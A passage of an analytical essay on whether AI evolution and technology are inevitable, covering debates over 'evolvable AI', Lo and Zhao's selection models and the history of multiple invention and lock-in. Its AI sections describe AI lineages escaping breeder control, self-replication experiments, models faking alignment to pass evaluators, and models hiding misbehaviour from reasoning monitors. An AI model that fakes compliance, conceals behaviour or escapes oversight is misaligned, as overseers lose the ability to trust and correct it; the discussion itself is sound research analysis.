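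Boudry and Friederich point out that domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill without losing control of their reproduction. The traits that evolve depend on what the breeders want, and the breeders here are the same competing companies and armies as in Hendrycks's fourth premise, so the reply is less reassuring than it first appears.

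Boudry and Friederich answer that competition doesn't have to erode safety. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to legal settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. They concede that AI has many more uses than an aircraft or a reactor, so regulators can't easily list the ways it might fail, and that even its designers don't fully understand how it works. AI failures can also be harder to notice than a plane crash, since the buyer of an AI system may not notice that it gives flattering answers instead of true ones.

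A clever system might also work out what its breeders want and hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich think this objection is close to circular, because a system that hides selfish aims must already have them. For the story to be Darwinian, each generation would have to become slightly more selfish without prompting the designers to select against it. That is a fair reply to Hendrycks, though it leaves open other ways for AI to become deceptive, as they acknowledge. It also misses the simpler problem that breeders can only select on what they observe. If looking helpful is easier than being helpful and breeders can't tell the two apart, they may select for the appearance of helpfulness, even if no system has a selfish aim to begin with.

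Boudry and Friederich agree with the other side that they would expect AI systems to seek dominance and resist being switched off if the systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power and money over many generations. They add that AI systems outside human control might plan their own successors instead of evolving blindly. This is a good reason to doubt that natural selection would cause a disaster, but it doesn't make a disaster less likely.

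### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) that human control over the breeding of "evolvable AI" may not last. The term means AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. Their abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, distinguishes two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and nobody sets the criteria.

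Researchers have experimented for decades with digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves with variations. In Tierra, these programs compete for memory and processing time, and no human chooses which ones survive. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* reports that parasites, parasites of those parasites, deception and arms races evolved there. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, from The Brighter Side of News, says that another system, Avida, rewards digital organisms for performing logic tasks, which puts it closer to breeding.

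Tierra is good evidence that selfish programs evolve readily once programs copy themselves freely. But its designers gave the programs that freedom inside a sealed environment, so we can't infer from the experiment how likely commercial AI systems are to acquire the same freedom.

Müller and his co-authors think some current research is moving in that direction. Their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks an agent, uses a language model to write a modified version, and tests the new version. Agents that perform better are more likely to be picked, and the changes can also improve the system's ability to modify itself. Boudry objects that humans chose the tests, which consist of fixing software bugs and solving programming exercises, so he considers the machine an efficient breeding programme.

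Even a breeder scenario could go wrong. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives several reasons. Developers breed AI for cognitive ability, which might help it escape, whereas farmers bred animals for traits such as milk or wool, which don't. Imperfect control also favours whatever evades it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Evolution could be very fast, because AI systems can pass on what they have learned and redesign themselves without waiting for lucky mutations. Nor does an organism need intelligence to do harm, since the rabies virus has none and still manipulates mammals.

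The team therefore wants AI reproduction to stay under central human control that is "absolute and complete", because by their argument partial control would only breed systems that are better at escaping. Such control is about the hardest thing to ask of governance. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anybody can copy and modify those. Central control would have to cover every country where somebody might do this, and one large gap would bring back the leakage problem from the growth example.

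### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry replied in his essay on the brooms and in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), and PNAS published a condensed version as a commentary in July. He agrees that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous but thinks it is much further off than Müller, Steels and Szathmáry suggest.

Boudry answers the argument that when thousands of users copy and modify open models, the result resembles ecology more than husbandry. He says these users are still breeders, however many there are. Medieval people bred crops and dogs without a central programme, and their varied preferences produced a variety of breeds. Some users will breed AI to be addictive or to hack, but he would blame them for the harm, as we blame tobacco companies for the harm from cigarettes. He is right about blame, but that may matter less for governance, because a regulator who can't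 find the breeders will struggle to prevent harm whatever their intentions are.

He responds to the worry about cognitive ability by arguing that people have bred chess computers for decades, and that these now beat every grandmaster without being any harder to control. But chess programs are a weak test because their developers reward them only for moves on a board, so a better program learns nothing about the people who run it. Developers of general AI systems reward success at tasks that involve persuading people, finding security flaws and working unsupervised, and these skills are much closer to those an escape would require.

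He also thinks feral AI would probably be survivable. Computer viruses and antivirus software have been in an arms race for decades without either side winning for good, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. They add that developers can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find in testing. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. They accept that this ability did not evolve but think it could allow an ecosystem to start.

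In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry is unconvinced. He argues that precaution also does harm, and blames it for tens of thousands of deaths from air pollution in places that rejected nuclear power. He notes that dog breeders, too, judged by outward behaviour for thousands of years, without knowing any genetics. And he thinks AI systems only appear to deceive, because a deceiver in the biological sense has something to gain, whereas a deployed model's future spread doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone.

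The last point is too strong, though it may be true of a single conversation. Developers decide which models to keep and build on partly by testing how they behave, so a tendency to fool the tests can affect which models survive. Boudry's own evidence that breeding works is that AI companies retrain models that behave badly and choose better-behaved ones for later releases. That process removes the deception the companies detect, but it might preserve deception they miss.

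In practical terms the two sides are fairly close. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, and Müller and his co-authors don't say that AI has already escaped its breeders. They disagree mostly about how near the boundary is, which is hard to settle without some way to measure it. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose assessing whether a deployed system can:

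- copy itself or start new instances
- pass on prompts, memories, tools or code
- vary what it passes on
- face selection by rewards, markets or survival
- act on the outside world, for instance through a browser or rented computers

They would also make developers of high-impact systems keep records of each system's ancestry and ban agents from acquiring cloud computing on their own. An inspector could use a checklist like this to find out who controls a system's reproduction, but not how dangerous the system is.

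### When helping humans pays

All these writers assume that AI systems that escaped human control would have little reason to be useful to people. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) built a mathematical model to find out when selection would favour helpfulness anyway.

The individuals in the model are AI instances, each a fixed amount of computing power running one copy of an AI model. Instances that share a behavioural policy, such as those of one model family, form a lineage. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting a few months to a year. In an ordinary generation, a self-directed instance spends everything it earns on making more instances. An aligned instance spends a share *c* of its earnings on providing a service to humans, such as maintaining infrastructure. Alignment here refers only to behaviour, not motives.

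If that were the only factor, self-directed instances would always win. Even if the services made humanity richer and better able to support AI, every lineage would benefit, including those that had contributed nothing.

The result changes because instances of a lineage share weights, data centres and power supplies, so they can all fail at once. Such a shock occurs with probability *p* in each generation, and the instances then depend on humans, who restore an aligned instance with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*. If *s* is 1, humans restore all the aligned instances and none of the self-directed ones. If *s* is 0.5, they are equally likely to restore either kind.

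Suppose that *p* is 5%, *c* is 10%, humans never make mistakes, and AI cannot restore itself. Over twenty generations with one shock, three lineages fare as follows:

- A wholly self-directed lineage grows fastest until the shock, and then dies out because nobody restores it.
- A wholly aligned lineage survives the shock intact but gives up 10% of its growth factor in each of the other nineteen generations.
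- A half-aligned lineage loses half its instances in the shock but gives up only 5% in each ordinary generation. It finishes about 40% larger than the wholly aligned one.

Helping humans insures a lineage against shocks but slows its growth in ordinary generations, so the lineage that grows fastest in the long run is only partly aligned. Let *f* be the share of a lineage's instances that are aligned. Per unit increase, raising *f* slightly adds *p*/*f* to the lineage's average logarithmic growth through shocks and subtracts (1 − *p*)*c*/(1 − *fc*) through ordinary generations. Long-run growth is fastest where these two effects balance, at *f* = *p*/*c*, which is 50% in this example.

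Two things reduce that share. Humans sometimes restore the wrong instances, and a lineage may be able to restore some of its own. If *a* is the lineage's capacity to restore itself, as a fraction of what humans can do for it, the share that selection favours is:

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *a*)/(2*s* − 1)

When the formula gives a negative number, selection favours zero alignment. With *p* at 2% and *c* at 10%, selection favours some alignment in a lineage that cannot restore itself only if humans judge correctly more than about 85.5% of the time. Even if they never misjudge, alignment disappears once a lineage can restore itself about 20% as well as humans can. That limit falls to about 13% if humans are right 95% of the time.

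These conditions are demanding, and even when humans meet them perfectly, only 20% of instances are aligned in this example. But humans can do better by also rewarding good behaviour in ordinary times. If a reward is worth a fraction *B* of what an instance normally earns, selection favours complete alignment whenever (2*s* − 1)*B* is at least *c*. With 95% accuracy, a reward of about 11% of normal earnings is enough. Customers already pay for AI systems that serve them well, so this part of the model may describe the present better than the insurance part.

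### How the incentive can disappear

The thresholds matter mainly because both conditions can change, and Lo and Zhao find several ways for selection to undermine them. A lineage can put resources into its own ability to recover. Once that protects it more than helping humans does, selection abruptly starts favoring self-recovery over helping humans, and the aligned share drops to zero. Growth can have the same effect without any new technology. If humans can restore only a fixed number of instances, each instance's share of that help shrinks as the AI population grows.

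Human selection may fail too. Checking which AI systems deserve help takes effort, and people who never check also benefit from the results. If the benefits are fully shared, those who check are at a disadvantage, and in the model they gradually disappear. A real society could avoid this by paying inspectors out of taxes, as it does for food safety. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that their model simplifies human institutions.

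In an extension of the model, aligned instances help the human population grow and self-directed ones make it shrink, with both effects increasing as AI becomes more abundant. Selection can then favour some alignment, but too little to stop humans from dying out. The outcome also depends on chance. In 1,000 simulated histories with the same starting point, humans reached the safe side within ten human generations in 52%. Early failures of AI systems helped them by slowing the growth of AI while humans became better able to support it.

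If AI can't restore itself at all, the human population in the model never dies out, because a shrinking population restores fewer AI instances and the AI population then collapses at the next shocks. An AI population that can maintain itself and outgrow humans doesn't face that limit. Parasites usually spare their host species partly because they need it, so Boudry's comparison of AI to parasites is reassuring only as long as AI depends on people for repairs, electricity and chips.

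### Penalties that select for pretence

Developers and regulators can also act as breeders directly, by restricting systems that misbehave. Lo and Zhao model this without shocks or rewards. An evaluator examines every instance and misclassifies a fraction *ε* of them. Instances that it judges to be self-directed lose a share *π* of their offspring. Four types compete:

- Self-directed instances ignore humans and usually pay the penalty. Their growth factor is proportional to 1 − (1 − *ε*)*π*.
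- Compliant instances really help, at cost *c*, but the evaluator sometimes penalises them by mistake. Theirs is (1 − *c*)(1 − *επ*).
- Display instances pay *c*<sub>D</sub> to look aligned and always pass, which gives 1 − *c*<sub>D</sub>.
- Escape instances pay *c*<sub>E</sub> to copy themselves outside human control, which gives 1 − *c*<sub>E</sub>.

The type with the highest growth factor eventually takes over. Suppose that helping costs 10%, display 15% and escape 20%, and that the evaluator is wrong 10% of the time:

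| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Self-directed |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Compliant |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Display |

A weak penalty doesn't deter anyone. A very strong one backfires, because the evaluator sometimes penalizes honest systems by mistake but never penalizes pretenders. In general, compliance beats self-direction when the penalty *π* is above *c*/(1 − 2*ε* + *cε*), and it beats both display and escape when *π* is below (*c*<sub>min</sub> − *c*)/[*ε*(1 − *c*)], where *c*<sub>min</sub> is the smaller of their losses. With these numbers, the penalty has to lie between about 12% and 56% for compliance to beat all three.

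In the earlier example of careful and fast firms, a harsher penalty could make up for poor detection because compliance could not be faked. When firms can fake compliance, a harsher penalty is a poor substitute for a more accurate evaluator. If the evaluator's error rate falls from 10% to 5%, the upper limit disappears, and any penalty above about 11% favours real compliance.

The table also counts against the claim that imperfect control always selects most strongly for escape. At a penalty of 30%, control is imperfect but honest compliance still wins, because a system loses more by escaping than by complying. But the model fixes the loss from escaping at 20%. If more capable systems could reduce it to less than about 12.7%, they would win by escaping at the same penalty. Müller and his co-authors have much the same worry about breeding for cognitive ability.

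Lo and Zhao cite some evidence that pressure can produce concealment. Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised AI models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, and under strong pressure the models hid the misbehaviour instead of giving it up. This happened while individual models were being trained, so it supports the idea of display but doesn't confirm the theoretical model's account of competing lineages.

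Success under control may not last either, because once the penalties end, selection favours whatever grows fastest without them. Suppose that helping humans leaves aligned systems with 5% fewer successors in each AI generation, humans no longer distinguish between helpful and unhelpful systems, shocks are rare, and AI goes through 50 generations in one human generation. The ratio of aligned to self-directed instances then falls to about 7.7% of its starting value in one human generation. If 99% of instances were aligned at the start, about 88% would still be aligned after one human generation and 37% after two.

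Alignment can decline much more slowly if humans keep favouring the systems that help them. In three simulated cases, at least 87% of instances were still aligned after one human generation, although the long-run levels were between 20% and 48%. The median time to approach those levels was 12 to 45 human generations, or at least several centuries. That would leave a lot of time to restore control, but a government that checked after a decade might well conclude that the alignment was permanent.

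### Numbers that nobody has measured

All of these results come from a model. Nobody knows how often a whole lineage of AI systems will fail at once, how much a system loses by being useful instead of self-serving, or how well future AI will be able to repair itself. Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. For example, the model shows that penalties may backfire, but not whether any existing penalty is strong enough to do so.

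Some results also depend on modelling choices. The share *p*/*c* changes with the length of a generation, which is partly a matter of definition. The insurance argument assumes that copies of the same AI model act independently, so that some help while others don't. If all the copies did the same thing, a mixed policy would lose its advantage, and selection would favour either always helping or never helping. Real copies probably act neither fully independently nor identically.

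The model's larger omission is the developers. Apart from the penalties, instances in the model multiply according to what they earn, whereas companies currently choose which AI systems to train and release, often for reasons of strategy, law or reputation. Boudry and Friederich would call this the most important fact about AI evolution today. The model is therefore more useful for thinking about a future in which AI systems largely control their own copying than for predicting next year's AI systems.

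The evaluator's error rate is probably the easiest of the missing numbers to estimate. A laboratory can train systems to misbehave, mix them with ordinary ones and count how many its tests catch. But the result covers only the kinds of misbehaviour, and the ways of hiding it, that the laboratory knows how to create.

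## What the history of invention shows about inevitability

Competition can only choose among technologies that people have already invented, so anyone who thinks the outcome is fixed also has to show that the inventions were inevitable. The Mechanize essay argues this from convergence, in which inventors working independently, or societies that had no contact with each other, arrive at the same technology.

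### Inventions that arrived twice

In 1922 the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, an article listing 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, for example, and four astronomers discovered sunspots in 1611. Ogburn and Thomas leaned towards answering yes. They suggested that the electric railway was bound to follow once there were railways and electric motors.

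The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961. He held that every discovery is in principle a "multiple", meaning one that several people make independently. Most discoveries have only one known discoverer, but Merton thought these were the odd cases that needed explaining. Many potential multiples leave no trace because scientists drop a problem when they hear somebody else is ahead. In *Convergence* (2010), the writer Kevin Kelly quotes the mathematician Jacques Hadamard saying he did this.

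Merton's best evidence comes from the chemist Henry Cavendish, who left many of his discoveries unpublished. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts how other people later made the same discoveries. These cases are more informative than nearly simultaneous discoveries because the later scientists reached the same results without access to Cavendish's work. But rediscovery could be slow. Georg Ohm published his law of electrical resistance in 1827, about 45 years after Cavendish had found it.

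Aluminium may be the strongest single case. The metal is abundant, but it binds so tightly to oxygen that it was still expensive in the early 1880s. An electric current can separate the two, but aluminium oxide melts only above 2,000°C. Charles Martin Hall, a recent graduate of Oberlin College in Ohio, looked for something that would dissolve the oxide at a lower temperature. He worked in his family's woodshed with homemade batteries and help from his sister Julia, who had also studied chemistry. He settled on cryolite, a mineral that melts at about 1,000°C. His clay crucible contaminated the melt until he lined it with carbon, and on 23 February 1886 he produced a few small globules of aluminium.

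Paul Héroult, born in the same year as Hall, had meanwhile discovered the same process in France. He filed a French patent on 23 April 1886. Hall didn't apply for an American patent until July, and he won the American rights only because he could prove the February date. Barnett and colleagues point out that neither man knew of the other's work. The process still supplies the world's aluminium.

It is fairly clear why this happened in 1886. Chemists had made aluminium with electricity in 1854, but their batteries cost far too much to run for industrial use. By the 1880s dynamos had made large currents cheap, and cryolite was already on sale. Without Hall, the invention would have come two months later.

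### What the lists leave out

Ogburn and Thomas matched inventions and discoveries loosely. Their entry for aluminium includes a third inventor, Cowles, whose electric furnace worked on a different principle and produced only alloys. Another entry is a theorem about hexagons, which Pascal deduced in 1639, Maclaurin around 1720 and Bessel in 1820. A gap of 181 years is poor evidence that a discovery becomes inevitable at a particular time. Discoveries counted as the same sometimes also differ in content. According to *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014), even energy conservation, the textbook example, was not really one simultaneous discovery.

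The bigger problem is that nobody can list the inventions that were never made, though their number can be estimated indirectly. Merton had collected 264 multiples, which are discoveries made independently by more than one person. Of these, 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three. In 1963 the historian Derek de Solla Price compared these counts with what would happen if 1,000 blindfolded people each reached for one of 1,000 apples at random. Two people would reach for the same apple in about 184 cases and three people in about 61, which is close to Merton's numbers. Nobody would reach for about 368 of the apples, which in this analogy stand for the inventions that were never made.

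Kelly reports that the psychologist Dean Simonton found the same Poisson pattern in 1,546 cases, and takes this as a sign that inventors are interchangeable. They may be, but the same curve implies that more than a third of the discoveries within reach were never made. The figure of 368 shouldn't be taken literally, since some discoveries are much bigger and easier to find than others, but the lists fit a world with many missed inventions at least as well as a world with none.

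A list of coincidences also doesn't show how common they are, because it leaves out the inventions that nobody duplicated. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy gathered studies that estimate the rate. Structural biologists deposit their protein models in a shared database before they publish, which let Hill and Stein find that two teams had worked on the same protein in 2.9% of cases. In a 1966 survey, 63% of scientists said somebody had beaten them to a result at some point in their careers, but the chance for any one project was only about 2.5%. For American patents, Clancy estimates a rate of about 0.02%, based on disputes between applicants who claimed the same invention.

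Suppose a researcher abandons an idea, and each year there is a 2% to 3% chance that somebody else publishes it. After 20 years, there is still a 54% to 67% chance that nobody has. Clancy warns that this calculation treats all ideas alike and assumes that the annual chance stays constant. Important ideas attract more people, so there are probably more people who would discover them if the first researcher didn't.

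Two studies looked at important papers. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) used citation data to find physics papers that seemed to have a twin, then checked 80 highly cited ones by hand. Of these, 64 counted as simultaneous discoveries, but in 30 of those cases the same authors had spread their findings over several papers. The remaining 34 were independent, out of 80 papers chosen because they seemed to have a twin. *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025) uses a larger sample and concludes, as Merton did, that breakthroughs are typically made more than once. It groups papers together when they independently displace the same earlier work in later citations. Two papers can make an older one obsolete in different ways, so this is better evidence that somebody else would have advanced the field than that they would have produced the same result.

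Merton was more careful about inevitability than many people who quote him. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) wrote that it holds only under conditions that nobody has properly identified. Historians know who succeeded, but usually not how many others tried and failed, so they can't tell how many capable people must work on a problem before a solution becomes likely. Merton warned that if a government funds only one team per problem to avoid duplication, the discovery may become "anything but inevitable", at least for a time. Funding policy can therefore steer the timing of a discovery, though Merton's concern was that governments would delay one by accident.

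Most of the famous rivals were also less independent than they look. Darwin and Wallace had both read Malthus on population. Héroult had read a French book on aluminium as a teenager, and Hall's chemistry teacher had studied in Germany, where some of the early work on the metal took place. When people with the same training and tools find the same thing, their shared training may explain it.

Wars offer a rough test of this, because they cut scientists off from one another. Clancy describes a study by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, who found that scientists' citations of papers from the enemy side fell by 85% after the First World War began. The titles of papers on the two sides became less alike each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians also specialised in different areas. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for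 20 years when he learned that a Soviet colleague knew a whole literature on it. Research in isolated communities therefore does diverge, and quickly. But the arrival of Soviet mathematics doesn't seem to have transformed American mathematics, which suggests that each side had found much of what mattered most.

### Societies that never met

Societies that had no contact with each other provide a cleaner test. The peoples of Mexico and Spain had been apart for over 10,000 years when Hernán Cortés landed in 1519. Barnett and colleagues list what the Aztecs and the Spanish had in common, including terraced and irrigated fields, street grids around public squares, dyed cotton, currency and the number zero. Kelly describes surprisingly specific parallels between hunters in the Amazon and in Southeast Asia, who both shoot poisoned darts from blowguns, pad the darts with fibre, hold the pipe with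 both hands near the mouth, and move the far end in small circles to aim.

Kelly also tried to measure the convergence. The archaeologist John Troeng had catalogued 53 prehistoric innovations that arose separately in three regions: Africa, western Eurasia, and eastern Asia and Australia. Twenty-two of them also appeared in the Americas. With a statistician's help, Kelly compared the order in which the innovations appeared in each region. The correlation was 0.93 for the first three regions and 0.85 for all four, where 1 would mean an identical order.

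These numbers are weaker evidence of inevitability than they seem. Troeng's catalogue includes only innovations that at least three regions made, so an invention unique to one region could not lower the score. Prerequisites also fix part of the order, since nobody can weave cloth without thread. And the first Americans brought their skills from Asia.

Kelly argues that some technologies appear in the same order everywhere without any obvious cause, and gives metalwork following pottery as an example. The example is wrong if hammered copper counts as metalwork, because people at Çayönü, in what is now Turkey, and around the Great Lakes of North America made copper beads before they had pottery.

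The wheel is the most discussed failure of convergence. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on small figurines, usually described as toys, but they had no carts, wagons or potter's wheels. They did have roads, including a raised Maya causeway that Drago says runs almost straight for over sixty miles. Macmillan's *Trade and Technology* gives the usual explanation, that Mesoamerica had no horses or oxen to pull anything. Drago replies that people could have pushed wheelbarrows.

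His reply is weaker than it seems. Europeans appear to have had carts for thousands of years before they adopted the wheelbarrow in the Middle Ages, so its absence from Mexico doesn't show that anyone there chose to do without it. But the European delay is also a problem for determinists, since Europeans already had the wheels and planks to make a wheelbarrow.

Barnett and colleagues also list writing and bureaucracy among the things that separate civilisations developed. The Inca, however, ran a large empire without writing in the usual sense. Officials kept records on the khipu, a set of coloured cords in which the type and position of each knot carried information. Macmillan describes its use for demographic, economic and political data. A determinist who called this convergence on record-keeping would be right, as would a critic who called it divergence from writing. Much of the dispute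 about inevitability is similar, because a technology looks more inevitable when people describe it more loosely.

Kelly accepts this and makes it part of his theory. He cites a history of the light bulb that counts 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison, with different filaments, wires and bases. He thinks electric light was inevitable but Edison's particular bulb was not. On his blog, The Technium, he also predicts that inventors will eventually prototype anything possible, but that most of these prototypes won't be widely adopted.

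In his example from the Second World War, six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States, most of them working in secret, each derived the formula that tells physicists whether a mass of uranium can sustain a chain reaction. All six had probably read the first papers on nuclear fission, which were published openly in 1939. Four of the teams treated the formula as mere theory. Only two used it in their experiments, and one of those went on to make the bomb. The teams' convergence on the physics did not determine which of them would use it.

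### How an early lead becomes permanent

When several versions of a technology are possible, the best one may not win. The economist Brian Arthur showed in 1989 that this can happen when a technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it, a property he called increasing returns. For example, more petrol cars lead to more filling stations and mechanics, which make the next petrol car more attractive.

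In Arthur's model, buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Suppose A's fans value A at 10 and B at 7, B's fans do the reverse, and every earlier buyer of a technology adds 1 to its value for everyone.

The first buyer takes the one they prefer. If the first four buyers all happen to be fans of A, then A is worth 7 + 4 = 11 to a fan of B, while B is worth only 10. The fan of B therefore buys A, as does everyone afterwards, so A's lead keeps growing. In general, people abandon their favourite once its rival's lead is larger than the difference in taste divided by the benefit that each earlier buyer adds. Here that is 3 ÷ 1 = 3, so a lead of four is enough.

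Until then, each buyer is equally likely to move the lead by one toward A or toward B. One technology gets four buyers ahead after 16 buyers on average, and each has an even chance of winning. An observer who knew everybody's tastes could predict that one technology would take the whole market, but not which one. Without increasing returns, A and B would each end up with about half of the buyers, whatever happened at the start.

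Economists call the lasting influence of early events path dependence, and the final state lock-in. The market can lock in the worse product. Suppose each purchase of B adds 2 to its value for later buyers, while each purchase of A still adds only 1. If the first four buyers are fans of A, which happens one time in 16, everyone still ends up with A. The 21st buyer, if a fan of A, then gets a product worth 30, but could have had one worth 47 if the first twenty had all chosen B.

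The model also shows what it costs to change course. In the first version, with no sales of B so far, a government that wanted the next fan of B to buy B would have to offer these subsidies:

| Buyers of A so far | Value of A to a fan of B | Value of B to a fan of B | Subsidy needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 10 | None |
| 4 | 11 | 10 | Just over 1 |
| 20 | 27 | 10 | Just over 17 |

This is the Collingridge dilemma in numbers, since the price of steering goes up with every sale.

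But lock-in isn't automatic. If the benefit stopped growing after the third buyer of each technology, A could never be worth more than 10 to a fan of B, and both technologies would survive. Arthur's buyers also can't plan ahead, but a company that owned B and knew B would improve faster could sell it below cost until it caught up.

### Keyboards and reactors

The most famous supposed case of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David argued that early typewriter makers arranged the letters to stop the type bars from jamming. Typists learned this layout, employers bought machines that typists could use, and new typists learned on those machines. The jamming disappeared but the layout stayed, even though August Dvorak had designed a supposedly faster one by the 1930s. David cited US Navy experiments which suggested that retraining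 typists on Dvorak's layout would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the Navy study was badly designed and that Dvorak himself had probably been involved in it. In a more careful government study in 1956, ten typists retrained on Dvorak needed well over 25 days to regain their old speed, and afterwards they improved more slowly than typists who had spent the time practising on QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis concluded that keeping QWERTY had not been an expensive mistake, because somebody would have made money by switching if the gains had been large.

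Liebowitz and Margolis seem to be right about efficiency, but this weakens the case for path dependence less than people often assume. If the two layouts are about equally good, quality cannot explain why billions of people use one and hardly anyone uses the other. France and Germany settled on slightly different arrangements of the same letters and have kept them. Liebowitz and Margolis do undermine the stronger claim that accidents lock societies into much worse technologies, and a convincing example of that would have to come from somewhere else.

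In 1990 the economic historian Robin Cowan proposed the light-water reactor as an example of a technology whose dominance was not inevitable. Most nuclear power stations use this design, which is cooled by ordinary water. In the early 1950s engineers were also working on reactors that used gas or heavy water, and it was far from obvious which would be best for generating electricity. The US Navy chose light water because it wanted a compact reactor for submarines. When the American government then wanted a civilian power station quickly, for reasons of Cold War prestige, the naval design was the one ready. The first large American station opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957.

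General Electric and Westinghouse later sold light-water nuclear plants at fixed prices, often at a loss, and gained experience that their competitors lacked. The US government also supported the design in Europe. France abandoned its own gas-cooled reactor design for light water in 1969.

Cowan thought light water might well have been the inferior choice, but this is hard to establish because the comparison relies on what engineers expected from reactors that never got as much money and practice. His account of how light water was chosen is better supported. The historical accident was a large government purchase, made for a purpose that had little to do with power stations. Military competition did decide the form of the technology, as Dafoe's theory would suggest, but it selected for reactors that fit inside a submarine. The lock-in was also incomplete, because Canada developed heavy-water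 reactors and still runs them.

### Eight histories of the same market

Historians can argue indefinitely about keyboards and reactors because each history happened only once. In a 2006 experiment called the Music Lab, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts ran a history several times. They invited 14,341 people, mostly young visitors to a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them, and download any they liked.

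The researchers randomly assigned participants to an independent group or to one of eight separate "worlds". The independent group saw only the names of the bands and songs. Participants in each world also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds offered the same songs and started with zero downloads, so if quality determined success, the same songs should have been the most downloaded in every world.

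Different songs won in different worlds, and in all eight worlds popular songs were more popular, and unpopular ones less popular, than in the independent group. The researchers measured quality by the independent group's downloads. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, ranked 26th out of 48 in quality but finished first in one world and 40th in another. A song among the five best had only about an even chance of finishing in the top five. In a second version, the researchers listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across the screen, and the outcomes became more unequal and harder to predict. The best songs still rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well.

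Salganik and Watts later tried to steer the market in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008) by inverting the popularity ranking, so that new participants thought the least popular songs were hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real. But the very best songs gradually recovered, and participants downloaded fewer songs overall.

Songs are a favorable test case for path dependence because tastes differ and a download costs nothing. An airline that buys a bad aircraft loses money whatever other airlines think of it. Quality should count for more than it did in the Music Lab experiment when performance is easy to measure and matters a great deal. But technologies can also have stronger increasing returns than songs do, because reactors and keyboards become cheaper or more convenient with use, while a song doesn't improve when more people download it. The experiment also started with 48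 finished songs, so it can show how unpredictable adoption is, but not whether somebody would have written the songs anyway.

### How different could things have been?

Clancy tries to put all this together in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*. He starts from Stephen Jay Gould's thought experiment of rewinding the history of life and letting it run again. Gould expected a very different result each time. Clancy thinks that rerunning the history of technology would also produce different results, but less so.

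His case for strong path dependence begins with the number of possible technologies. Most inventions combine things that already exist, and the number of possible combinations grows extremely fast. A hundred components can form 4,950 pairs, 161,700 groups of three and over 17 trillion groups of ten. Inventors can try only a tiny fraction of these. Their search is haphazard, and whichever technology gets an early lead tends to keep it.

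Clancy then gives reasons why the differences may have limits. Most combinations may be useless, which would leave far fewer options than the arithmetic suggests. The laws of nature are the same for everybody, and people can probably discover them by many routes. Inventors can also look ahead, which evolution can't. He concludes that policy can do a lot to change the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but that the major paradigms would probably appear eventually.

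This fits the evidence fairly well. Hall and Héroult converged on a process that chemistry strongly favoured, while the choice of reactor depended on who was buying. The weak point is the word "eventually", because Clancy doesn't say how many years it means. Ohm's law came about 45 years late, and the European wheelbarrow came millennia late. A delay of either length would matter a great deal to the people living through it.

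Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, thinks the range of technological options is wider than most people assume. He has collected about 160 possible cases of technological delay and restraint, and his 2026 essay series gives examples of premodern societies whose technologies diverged. Cahokia, a large city on the Mississippi, maintained a complex hierarchy without a writing system, and Pacific islanders navigated with charts made of sticks.

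A determinist can reply that these were not industrial societies. On this view, premodern peoples could keep using unusual technologies because competition was slower and markets were weaker than they are now. Heilbroner took a similar position in a later essay, writing that technical change looks more contingent before capitalism.

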